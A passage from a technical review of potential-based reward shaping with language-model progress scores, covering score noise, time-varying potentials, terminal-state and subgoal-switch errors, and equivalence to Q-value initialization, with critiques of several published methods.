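
ProgressCounts does not guarantee policy invariance because its bonus is not a difference of potentials. An agent may therefore earn more by seeking out rare levels than by finishing the task. With a fixed λ, this problem would fade as the visit counts grew. However, Sarukkai and colleagues rescale the bonuses to an average of 0.001 per step and multiply the base reward by 0.05. If the rescaling continues throughout training, the average bonus does not shrink, and 50 steps of average bonuses add up to as much as a base reward of 1 after scaling.

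## When a language model's answers are random or change over time

A progress function written as code always returns the same number for the same state. A language model that scores states directly may not, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Given the same state twice, it may score a robot's progress toward opening a door as 0.6 and then 0.45. The score network in VLM-PBRS has a related problem, because its scores change with each retraining. Shaping can keep its guarantee in both cases, but only if the program uses the right number in each reward.

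### What a score has to satisfy

If a prompt describes the current state and asks for a number from 0 to 1, the program must clip any answer outside that range to keep the score bounded. It must also replace the score with 0 whenever an episode ends, because a model will naturally score a finished task near 1. The shaping reward must use the agent's discount factor, and the prompt must not reveal the action the agent is about to take.

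Φ must also be a function that assigns one number to each state. A model that samples its answers can give a different number each time it is queried about the same state, so its answers are not a potential in the sense of the 1999 theorem, even if they are right on average.

### Potentials that change with time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that depend on time as well as on the state. Their shaping reward is

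F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived at s, and t′ the time at which it arrives at s′. The program fixes a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts that same number when the agent leaves, even if the potential function has changed in between.

Let X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on be the numbers recorded for the successive states of an episode. As in the 1999 proof, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards collapses to

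γᴺX_N − X₀.

The values between X₀ and X_N cancel, whatever their source. X_N is 0 by the rule for terminal states, and X₀ is fixed before the agent acts.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that contained no information. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Whenever the agent entered a cell, the program gave that cell a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The potentials never settled, but agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route. They took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

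The VLM-PBRS experiments lacked a control with random potentials, which were harmful in this maze. The maze result may not apply to robot arms, because the maze's per-step penalty already encourages an agent to try new actions, while a sparse reward does not.

Random potentials can also help. In another of Devlin and Kudenko's tests, two agents had to coordinate to earn 10, lost 10 if they failed, and could instead take a safe option worth 5. Without shaping, the agents earned 10 in fewer than 10% of runs. With random potentials, they did so in more runs, and no run settled on the losing combination. For several agents, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating. It does not guarantee which equilibrium the agents reach, and here the extra exploration happened to lead to the better one more often.

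### One query per visit or two

The maze experiment suggests that a program should ask the language model for a score once when the agent enters a state, record it, and use it in the rewards for both entering and leaving that state. The recorded score can count as part of the state, like LEARN's action tallies, and the guarantee holds for the same reason.

A program might instead compute each shaping reward from scratch, with one query for the new state and another for the old one. Every state in the middle of the episode then gets two separate answers, Y on arrival and X on departure, and the sum becomes

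−X₀ + γ(Y₁ − X₁) + γ²(Y₂ − X₂) + …

If the model answers 0.6 when the agent arrives in a state and 0.45 when it leaves, a difference of 0.15 remains in the return, discounted by the time at which it arises. Both answers come from the same prompt, so these differences are zero on average. The expected return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policies are unchanged. On any single path, however, the differences do not cancel.

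Suppose the answers are independent and have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the summed shaping rewards is then

σ²[1 + 2(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …)],

which approaches σ²(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²) in long episodes. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 99.5, so score noise of 0.1 gives the return a standard deviation of about 1.0. With one recorded score per visit, only X₀ contributes, and the standard deviation stays at 0.1.

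| Steps in the episode | One recorded score | Fresh query for each term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

A goal reward of 1 on the 50th step is worth 0.61 after discounting, less than the noise from fresh queries in an episode of that length.

Recording the scores helps less when an agent learns from single steps. Each shaping reward contains two noisy scores whether or not they are recorded, so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. If a task takes 50 steps and the score climbs evenly from 0 to 1, true progress adds about 0.02 per step, and the noise is seven times as large. Recording helps most when the agent learns from returns over long stretches, where the errors can cancel.

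### Averaging, storing and fitting

Averaging k answers divides the noise by the square root of k. A program that makes fresh queries would need about 100 answers per term, or 200 per step, to match the 0.1 achieved with one recorded answer. Averaging is more useful when combined with recording. Four answers per visit then cut the noise in each shaping reward from 0.14 to 0.07. Averaging does not remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

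A program can also store each state's score and reuse it throughout training. The noise then becomes a fixed error, like the wrong score of cell 2, and the 1999 theorem applies unchanged. In a small grid, one query per state is enough, but a bad score would never be corrected, so it is worth averaging a few answers and storing the average. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the program would have to group similar states and give each group one score.

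A network trained on the model's answers does this grouping automatically, but retraining changes the potentials it outputs. If retraining raises a state's potential from 0.4 to 0.7 while the agent is in it, the program still has to subtract 0.4 when the agent leaves.

Each time VLM-PBRS retrains the network that scores states, it recomputes the shaping rewards in its replay buffer. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to do this. For example, a stored step might go from a state scored 0.4 to one scored 0.5, which the retrained network scores 0.7 and 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the original shaping reward was 0.095. If the program updates both scores, the reward becomes 0.092. If it updates only the arrival state's score, the reward becomes 0.392, and nothing later in the episode cancels the excess.

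Bahrpeyma argues that the published description of VLM-PBRS leaves unclear which of these the program does, and he treats the guarantee as an open question. Müller and Kudenko's published algorithm recomputes the rewards "using updated" scores, which most naturally means that it updates both terms. On that reading, each retraining sets up a new problem with a fixed potential, and all these problems have the same optimal policies. The 1999 theorem covers each of them, while the 2012 theorem that Müller and Kudenko cite covers potentials recorded on arrival.

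The agent still has to adjust after each retraining. When a state's potential rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the correct value of every action there falls by 0.3, and the agent's estimates are wrong until it relearns them. For the same reason, shaping with a changing potential is not equivalent to raising the agent's initial value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no initial values can reproduce changes that come later.

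*Length Value Model* (2026), which is about predicting the length of a language model's output token by token, recommends avoiding these problems by training the potential in advance and then freezing it. It warns that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential is updated together with the policy. That is true of the 1999 theorem, and the 2012 extension covers changing potentials only for programs that record scores on arrival. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* similarly notes that the results for changing potentials do not cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

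Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on what the agent has learned or stored, such as a network trained on the agent's own images. He argues that one should not claim invariance for the original task when using them. If the scores are recorded, the sum of shaping rewards still telescopes on every path, but the learning problem changes as the agent progresses, and convergence theorems usually assume a fixed problem.

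### Prompts that include history

A prompt may describe the agent's last few moves as well as its current state. This is safe with recorded scores, because the history is fixed by the time the agent chooses its next action. Fresh queries can introduce a bias. Suppose the arrival prompt mentions the move the agent just made and the departure prompt leaves it out. If mentioning the move raises the average answer by only 0.01, the differences between the two answers no longer average zero. Over a long episode with γ = 0.99, they add up to 0.99 after discounting, almost as much as a goal reward of 1, and the agent keeps collecting them as long as it avoids finishing. The same can happen when the model scores states in one running conversation, because each new prompt includes its earlier answers.

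The action about to be taken must stay out of the prompt, for the same reason that look-ahead advice needed a correction.

A programmer might also ask the language model whether the last move was a good one and use the answer as a bonus. Adding that bonus directly to the reward could reward an agent for repeating moves that the model rates highly. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to convert such bonuses into a potential-based form. The method was designed for intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards for novelty or curiosity. In the form that Bahrpeyma gives, the agent receives each bonus as usual, and the last step subtracts their discounted sum, so the bonuses add up to zero over the episode. A bonus must not depend on actions taken after it, and a language model's immediate judgment of a move meets this condition.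 In a DoorKey grid and a cliff-walking task, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a poor policy and could also speed up training.

### A framework for direct scores

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) set out to prove that direct scores from a language model are safe. In their method, a language model first splits the task into at most 12 subgoals. During training, it gives a score from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant. A checker decides when a subgoal is done and moves on to the next. The model can also revise the list of subgoals at fixed intervals or when the agent has spent too long on one of them. The agent's policy takes the state s and the current subgoal g as input.

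Their central proposition is that, for any bounded Φ, a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal in the original task, however wrong the scores are. The proof adapts the telescoping argument and relies on several premises that do not fully hold in the framework.

The proof assumes, among other things, that Φ is a function of the state and the subgoal. Hounwanou and colleagues assume that the text describing each state is deterministic, but they don't assume this about the scores. They warn that the proof fails if the scores are "noisy in ways that violate boundedness". Clipped scores are always bounded, so the risk from noise is that the program uses different scores for the same visit to a state. Recording one score per visit prevents this.

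Hounwanou and colleagues also warn that shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the answers are malformed or out of range. The theorem contains no such threshold. If the program records some number for every failed answer and uses it in both terms of the shaping reward, the sum telescopes even when every answer fails. If it skips the shaping reward instead, a single failure can make the agent prefer a loop to the goal. In a loop of three states with scores of 0.6, no valid answer, and 0.2, the program skips both steps around the failed answer, so the agent is not penalized for dropping from 0.6 to 0.2. It then receives 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394 for returning to the start. Repeating the loop forever gives a discounted return of about 13, far more than a goal reward of 1.

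The score substituted for a failed answer affects learning speed. If the failure falls between two scores of 0.6, recording it as 0 gives the agent −0.6 and then 0.594, two large and meaningless signals. Repeating the previous score gives −0.006 both times.

### The score of the last state

The proof also assumes that the episode never ends, so that the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. However, Hounwanou and colleagues check their proposition on a three-state problem that does end. Going forward takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and then to the terminal state s₂, with a reward of 1 for the last step. The other action, available in both s₀ and s₁, gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to s₀. With γ = 0.9, going straight from s₀ to s₂ gives a return of 0.9.

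The paper tests four potentials and finds the same best policy each time. With Φ = 1 everywhere, it reports a shaped return of 0.71. Each step's shaping reward is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, so the return is −0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.71 only if the terminal state also has a potential of 1. With a terminal potential of 0, the return would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The paper attributes the gap between the change in return and −Φ(s₀) to a leftover term that vanishes, but here that term is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The most extreme potential gives a return of −5.05, which also suggests a nonzero terminal potential, since it would fit potentials of 10 for s₀ and 5 for the terminal state s₂.

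The paper's four potentials happen to leave the best policy unchanged, but others do not. The following case is not in the paper but follows from its printed rewards. If Φ is −3 in all three states, including the terminal one, it is bounded, so the proposition should cover it. Each step then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3.

| Policy | Base return | Φ = −3 everywhere | Φ = −3, terminal state 0 |
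|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the end | 0.90 | 1.47 | 3.90 |
| Cycle between s₀ and s₁ | −0.47 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

With a terminal potential of −3, an agent that cycles forever earns more than one that finishes. Setting the terminal potential to 0 makes finishing better by 1.37, the same margin as in the base task.

A score between 0 and 1 cannot cause this failure, because a leftover that is zero or positive never makes ending the episode less attractive, but it can make the wrong ending attractive. Suppose an episode ends when the agent steps into lava three steps away, and the model scores that state 0.9 because the lava is next to the object named in the subgoal. With γ = 0.99, the leftover is worth 0.87. Reaching the goal on the 20th step is worth 0.83 if the model scores the goal state 0 for the current subgoal, so the agent would choose the lava.

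Grześ gives an example with two endings. The worthless ending has a potential of 1,000, and the ending worth 100 has a potential of 10. The agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. He had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but found that this only moves the problem one step back, because the states just before the endings can have equally misleading potentials. Instead, the potential of the last state has to be zero.

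### When the subgoal changes

Hounwanou and colleagues state that the rule for switching subgoals does not affect their argument. Their printed algorithm computes the shaping reward as

γΦ(next state, current subgoal) − Φ(current state, current subgoal)

and only afterwards checks whether to switch. Suppose the agent enters state s at time t + 1 and completes the old subgoal there. The reward for entering s contains the score for the old subgoal, while the reward for leaving it subtracts the score for the new one. Their formulas therefore leave a residual of

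γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(s, old subgoal) − Φ(s, new subgoal)]

at every change of subgoal, whether it comes from completing one or from revising the plan. The paper does not mention this term.

The residual usually acts as a bonus for completing subgoals. An agent that has just picked up a key might score 1 for "pick up the key" and 0.2 for "open the door". If this happens on the tenth step with γ = 0.99, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.72. If the key was not needed and a direct route reached the goal in 20 steps, the agent would still do better to fetch the key, even if that made the trip 200 steps longer. Revising the plan can give the agent more of these bonuses, because each revision can add new subgoals to complete.

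To repair this, the program can switch subgoals before it computes the reward and use the new subgoal in the arrival term:

γΦ(next state, new subgoal) − Φ(current state, current subgoal).

The new subgoal is known before the agent next acts, so the pair of state and subgoal can serve as an enlarged state. The sum telescopes again, provided the last state of the episode has a potential of 0. Bahrpeyma treats potentials that depend on the current step of a plan in the same way, and so does not need a theorem about potentials that change over time.

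With this repair, completing a subgoal can bring a penalty. If the score falls from 0.9 for the old subgoal to 0.2 for the new one, the shaping reward is −0.70. The best policy is unaffected, but an agent early in training would learn to avoid completing the subgoal. Counting finished subgoals, as PRM4RL does, fixes this. With Φ = (finished subgoals + score)/12, completing the subgoal raises the potential from 0.075 to 0.1, and the shaping reward is 0.024.

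### The planner audit and the pilot

Subgoals that serve no purpose are common in practice. Hounwanou and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid and compared its plans with handwritten ones. The program could read every answer. The model's plans averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the handwritten plans, and contained 54.8% of the handwritten subgoals in the right order. On average, 5.3 subgoals in each plan matched no handwritten subgoal. Under the printed reward formula, the agent could earn a bonus for completing each unmatched subgoal.

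The audit may underrate the model because it counts a match only when a generated subgoal contains at least half of the main words of the handwritten one. For example, "turn left to face the wall" may be a sensible move on the way to a key, but it does not match "go to the key" because it lacks the word "key".

A related problem occurred in a small training experiment on a DoorKey grid. The checker looked for phrases such as "pick up" followed by an object, but the model's plans described low-level moves. In three runs of 30,000 steps, the checker never marked a subgoal as complete, so the agent never advanced through its plan. At the end of training, agents with a plan succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for agents without one. However, the ranges overlapped widely, and the task normally takes about 500,000 steps to learn.

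Hounwanou and colleagues had switched shaping off in these runs, so the runs don't test the scores. At roughly two queries per step, shaping would have taken weeks on their processor. That rate suggests they queried the model separately for each term of the shaping reward. Recording one score per visit would halve the number of queries and remove most of the noise in the return.

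## Heuristics placed in value estimates instead of rewards

A shaping reward changes an agent's behaviour by changing its estimates of future reward. A program can instead write a language model's advice directly into those estimates. For a simple learner and a fixed potential, both methods produce the same behaviour.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The action value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. In its basic form, Q-learning stores one such number for every state and action in a table. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes one update:

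Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The max is the highest value of any action in s′, or 0 if s′ is terminal. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the update corrects.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other receives no shaping reward, but its initial values for each state s are higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same steps, their values for s always differ by exactly Φ(s).

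The proof is by induction. The difference is Φ(s) at the start. Suppose this is still true before some step, and let Q be the shaped learner's table. The unshaped learner's error is then

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Combining the two potentials into F gives r + F + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), which is the shaped learner's error. Both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount, and their values still differ by Φ(s). Both assign terminal states a value of 0, so the argument holds only if Φ is 0 there, which policy invariance also requires.

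In the row of five cells, let α be 0.5 and let the shaped learner's values start at 0. For the step from cell 0 to cell 1, its error is the shaping reward, 0.26, so its value for "right" in cell 0 rises to 0.13. The unshaped learner's values start at 0.1 in cell 0 and 0.4 in cell 1. Its error for the same step is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, so its value for "right" in cell 0 rises from 0.1 to 0.23. In cell 0, each learner's value for "right" is now 0.13 higher than its value for "left".

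*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict", because both learners must see the same samples. Wiewiora's second theorem weakens this objection. Most exploration rules, including ε-greedy, depend only on the differences between the values in a state, so after the same history both learners choose their next action with the same probabilities. Two runs may diverge by chance, but neither learner is faster on average.

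The equivalence also means that the size of a potential matters as well as how it ranks states. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that a learner whose initial values are too low may need exponential time to first reach a goal. In a deterministic environment, optimistic initial values keep this time polynomial. Adding 0.5 to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change their ranking, but it makes the agent more likely to try new actions.

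With the perfect potential on the 25-by-25 grid, a correct move has a shaped value of 0. Müller and Kudenko argue that the best starting value lies between 0 and the value of the least bad mistake, because the agent then prefers a correct move as soon as it has tried it.

### Where the equivalence stops

A neural network has to be trained to output Φ(s) before learning begins. The fit is approximate, and every later update for one state also shifts the values of others. Keeping Φ outside the network and adding it to the output restores the equivalence with reward shaping, because the errors and weight updates are then the same. Wiewiora expected shaping to remain useful in continuous state spaces, since Φ can be a function that the learner couldn't represent.

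Starting values also cannot reproduce potentials that change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko proved.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO have no Q-table to choose actions from. The nearest counterpart is the critic, a network that estimates the return from each state, and methods without a critic have no initial values to set. Adding Φ to a critic's initial values would have the same effect as shaping if the critic were a table that learned from single steps, but PPO's critic is a neural network that learns from multi-step returns. PRM4RL's theorem on initial values therefore applies to Q-learning but not to its PPO agents.

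### LLM-guided Q-learning

Unlike a potential on states, a starting value can differ between two actions in the same state. *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (Wu, 2024) uses this to guide which actions the agent tries. From a description of the task, GPT-4 writes a Python function that returns a few triples (s, a, Q) of state, action and value. "Good" triples have a high value, and "bad" ones have a value of zero or less. Before training, the program fits the value network to these triples by minimising the squared difference between the network's output and each Q.

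The agent then trains normally with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy network and two value networks and uses the lower of the two value estimates. In an online version, a person who sees the agent wasting time can comment at any point, and the language model turns the comment into new triples.

Wu argues that potential-based shaping cannot give advice about actions. This overlooks the look-ahead and look-back forms that Wiewiora and colleagues introduced in 2003.

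The experiments cover eight simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, until average performance reached 80% of the peak.

| Task | Good + bad triples | TD3 | Best of four baselines | TD3 with GPT-4's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 3 + 1 | failed | all failed | 140 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1 + 2 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| Pendulum | 2 + 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
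| Hopper | 1 + 1 | 474 | 474 | 269 |
| Walker2d | 1 + 1 | 569 | 524 | 514 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 + 2 | 844 | 716 | 689 |
| Ant | 0 + 2 | 444 | 444 | 389 |
| Humanoid | 1 + 1 | 664 | 444 | 594 |

The mountain car result is the most convincing, because the task, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, is a standard test of hard exploration. Most of the other gains over TD3 are between 10% and 20%. On Humanoid, the advice consisted of only two points in a space of 376 state variables and 17 action variables. It is hard to attribute a 10% gain to the content of those two points, and a control with two random triples would have helped test this.

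### Q-shaping

Wu (2024), in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, extends the method to 20 tasks, including nine from Meta-World and three with drones. GPT-4o also reads the simulator's configuration file. Training then goes as follows:

1. Twenty agents explore for 5,000 steps each.
2. The program fits each agent's value network to the good and bad triples.
3. It also trains the policy network directly, pulling it towards the good actions and pushing it away from the bad ones.
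4. The agents explore for another 10,000 steps, and the program discards the ten that perform worst.
5. The other ten continue, and the reported result is their average.

Wu reports an average improvement of 16.87% over the best of PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3 on each task, and 55.39% over TD3, measured by the steps needed to reach 80% of the best baseline's peak. The baselines had ten runs each, with no mention of discarding any. A test on four Meta-World tasks gives an idea of how much this matters:

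| Steps needed | Close door | Open drawer | Sweep into hole | Close window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | failed | failed | failed | 760,000 |
| With steps 2 and 3 | 30,000 | 275,000 | 860,000 | 365,000 |
| Also discarding half the agents | 25,000 | 265,000 | 790,000 | 215,000 |

Discarding the worse half of the agents reduced the step count by 17% on average, about as much as the main reported gain over the best baseline. The step counts also exclude each discarded agent's 15,000 steps.

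The advice itself clearly helped, since TD3 failed on three of these tasks without it. However, the test switched steps 2 and 3 on together, so step 3, which is a form of imitation, could account for most of the benefit.

On the same four tasks, the agents' peak performance was on average 253.80% higher than that of the better of Text2Reward and Eureka. The comparison is weak because Wu ran only one round of Eureka's search instead of five. Neither of Wu's papers compares the method with potential-based shaping.

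### Does later experience correct a wrong value?

Both papers claim that wrong advice only wastes some exploration and doesn't bias the final policy. The advice is likely to be wrong fairly often. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, a 2025 paper that adds a language model's suggestions to agents' observations, 73% of 30 sampled suggestions matched the optimal action.

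The proof uses the standard Q-learning result that one round of exact updates over every state and action multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 falls to 1 or less after about 230 rounds, whatever caused it. This requires that the program eventually stop adding advice and that every round cover every state-action pair. For an agent that learns from its own steps, the usual convergence theorem requires it to try every action in every state infinitely often.

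The values also converge to the optimum for the collected data, not for the task. If the data contain no route to the goal, the agent can converge without learning to reach it. Wu acknowledges this limitation and proposes the heuristic as the solution, which works only if the heuristic is good.

A further theorem bounds the number of samples needed. The bound has no term for the advice, so it is the same whether the advice is good, bad or absent. The lemma behind the bound cannot be right as stated. It limits how far any value estimates can be from the optimum for the data, but adding 100 to every estimate would increase the distance without changing the limit. The limit also grows as visits become rarer, and it is infinite for a state-action pair that the agent has never tried.

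How fast learning corrects a wrong value depends on whether the value is too high or too low. In the row of five cells, suppose a model assigns −1 to the step right from cell 2, and all other values start at 0. The agent makes a random choice on one step in ten, and α is 0.5. It then steps right from cell 2 on about one visit in 20, instead of one in two. If it goes on to the goal each time, the value rises to −0.5, then −0.025, then 0.325, and the agent starts to prefer going right only after the third update. The correction takes three steps right, but the agent needs about 60 visits to cell 2 to make them.

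Suppose the model instead writes 1 for the step left in cell 0, where the agent bumps into a wall and stays put. Each try moves the value toward 0.9 times itself, so it falls by only 5%. It takes 45 tries to drop below 0.1, and it remains the highest value in the cell until the agent finds a better action by chance. Overestimates do shrink because the agent keeps trying those actions, but it avoids actions with underestimated values and so doesn't correct them.

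Wu tested whether an agent could recover from bad advice on Pendulum by telling it to let the pendulum hang down and stay still. The agent recovered whether it received the advice at the start, during training, after convergence or every 10,000 steps. An agent that received the same advice as a plain reward bonus did not recover. That bonus was not potential-based, so it could permanently change the optimal policy. Pendulum gives feedback at every step, and TD3 solves it in 5,000 steps, so the agent soon has evidence against the advice. We can therefore infer little from this test about tasks with sparse rewards, where that evidence arrives late.

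### Written values and shaping rewards compared

Writing values takes very few queries, since one answer with a handful of triples replaces the roughly 5,000 comparisons in VLM-PBRS. But a written value is compared with the values of other actions in the same state, so it has to be on the scale of the task's returns. A potential, by contrast, can have any bounded scale and still preserve policy invariance.

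Wu also argues that bad advice shows up sooner in Q-shaping because the agent's behaviour changes immediately, while a researcher using reward shaping has to wait until training ends. This can't be true in tabular learning with a fixed potential, since both learners behave identically. The quick effect in Q-shaping probably comes from training the policy directly. Performance after 15,000 steps is also only a rough guide to performance on a task like sweeping, which takes 790,000 steps.

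If the agent visits a state only once, an error in that state's potential remains in the estimate for the step that led there. When Φ(s′) is 0.5 too high, one update with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 leaves that estimate 0.225 too high until the agent takes the same step again. Errors in a table's starting values have the same effect. A wrong value written into a network also spreads to similar states, including ones the agent visits often, where the agent then has to correct it. A wrong potential affects only the steps into and out of its state, and the two effects cancel for a learner that uses long returns.

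### Later methods

*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shifts from Wu's earlier use of heuristics in values to suggestions for actions. In its method, VARL, GPT-5 suggests a better action for each of the agent's recent steps. The policy learns to imitate a suggestion only where it differs from the agent's preferred action, and for most tasks training stops using suggestions after 30,000 of up to 500,000 steps. The value networks learn only from real rewards, so a bad suggestion doesn't directly change the value estimates.

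VARL learned faster than plain SAC on simulated and real robot tasks. On two tasks it did about as well as two methods that learn a reward from a model's judgments, and on a third it did better than both. Wu and colleagues count 3 queries for VARL and 5,000 for each of those two methods, but each VARL query covers 500 steps, so the model supplies 1,500 suggestions in total.

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, return to Wiewiora's form and give every action in a state the same starting value. They do this because they found that a network trained on the advised actions tends to copy the wrong ones and has to unlearn them. In their method, a language model writes a policy as a program, a network learns to imitate it, and the imitator acts in the environment. A second network learns the average return V(o) that follows each observation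 o, and the agent starts with Q(o, a) = V(o). This is equivalent to shaping with a potential that comes from measured returns rather than a language model's estimate.

To test the effect of bad advice, they replaced one or two of the program's sub-skills, such as finding the key, with random actions. Agents still learned faster than agents without advice. The advice also guided some of their exploration during training, so the starting values may account for only part of the gain. If the advised policy never reached the goal, every return would be 0 and the starting values would contain no information.

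*Memory Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) adjusts the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's average, and leaves the reward unchanged. The adjustment measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches subgoals from a language model and the agent's own past successes. Preliminary results show faster early learning. Keeping the reward unchanged does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because the policy is trained on the advantage. An adjustment that favours certain actions and never fades could bias the policy permanently.

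## Misjudged progress and slower learning

People often summarise the guarantee behind potential-based shaping as "a wrong potential can only slow learning". Müller and Kudenko (2026) state the mathematical basis for this: shaping leaves the ordering of policies the same whether or not the potential is correct. Getting from there to the summary takes four premises:

- The program applies the formula correctly, with γ, the base reward, one score per visit and a potential of zero at the end of every episode. Several of the systems described so far break at least one of these conditions.
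- The agent trains until it finds the best policy. The theorem ranks policies, but it does not predict which one an agent will have after a million steps. If training stops too early, "slower" means that the agent has not learned the task.
- The agent sees enough of the state to act on it. The theorem is about policies that see everything, while a robot may have a single camera.
- Mistakes made during training cost nothing. An agent that eventually learns to avoid lava may fall into it thousands of times first.

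### Five ways to misjudge progress

The table gives an invented example of each error, with γ = 0.99. The last two columns show the shaping reward the agent would receive if Φ were the true progress and the one it receives from the wrong score.

| Error | What the agent does | True progress | Score | Reward from true progress | Reward from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour scored as regression | Walks back from a dead end towards the only gap | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.095 | −0.103 |
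| Useless change scored as progress | Waves its gripper over a shirt | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.50 | −0.002 | 0.295 |
| Flat scores | Moves a cup closer to the shelf | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.094 | −0.009 |
| Undone step missed | Drops the cup | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.60 | −0.303 | −0.006 |
| Similar views confused | Touches a pot's lid for the first time | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.80 | 0.098 | 0.692 |

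Detours are a problem when the score measures something that has to get worse before it gets better. In the Mountain Car task, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the car's speed as the potential. This is sensible overall, but the car has to slow down every time it changes direction, which lowers the potential.

A visible change can earn a high reward even if it does nothing to advance the task. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, with the instruction "unfold the shirt", and asked for a reward at each time step. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next, so any movement counted as progress.

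Flat scores often come from overestimating progress early on. *TOPReward* (2026) scores a video by the probability that a vision-language model gives to the answer "True" when asked whether the robot has followed the instruction. *Robometer* (2026) uses a model trained on robot data. In plots for ten tasks, *SARM2* (2026) shows both methods' scores approaching 1 early in successful attempts and staying there. A flat potential gives the agent no more guidance than the sparse reward does.

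If the scorer misses a dropped cup, the agent gets almost no penalty for dropping it and almost no reward for picking it up again. PRM4RL's detection function would similarly miss a lost grip if it checked the door's angle before the grip.

The pot lid example is based on one in *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). A robot handles the lid in the first step and again in the fourth, after moving a pumpkin from the pot to a plate. A close-up of the lid might not show which step the robot is on. A network trained to predict progress from such images may predict the average of the two true progress values for both steps, which is wrong for both.

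Each of these scores could still be a valid potential if the state contains everything the score depends on. For the pixel-change program, for example, the state must include both the previous frame and the current one. The remaining question is how much the errors harm the agent while it is learning.

### Navigation with a limited view

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this on two small grid worlds. Their potentials are distances computed from the map, not scores from a language model, so the results show how agents respond to good and bad guidance but not how often a language model would provide each kind.

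The agent has to cross a line of wall (SimpleCrossing) or lava (LavaCrossing) through a single gap, on a 9-by-9 map that changes every episode. It sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells and has no memory. An episode lasts at most 324 steps, and the base reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken)/324. One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other is minus the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Each distance is divided by its starting value, so Φ begins at −1. The straight-line potential makes the detour error because it can favor moving toward a wall or lava.

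The guarantee holds despite the agent's limited view. The shaping rewards telescope on every path, whatever the agent can see, so they barely affect the difference in return between two policies. A small effect remains because Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential when time runs out. The limited view can still make learning harder, because the agent has to estimate future shaping rewards that depend on its distance from a goal it may not see.

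They trained agents with PPO for 3 million steps, with ten runs per setting, and registered their main comparisons in advance. The table shows the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training.

| Task | View | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing | 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing | 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
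| SimpleCrossing | 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing | 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

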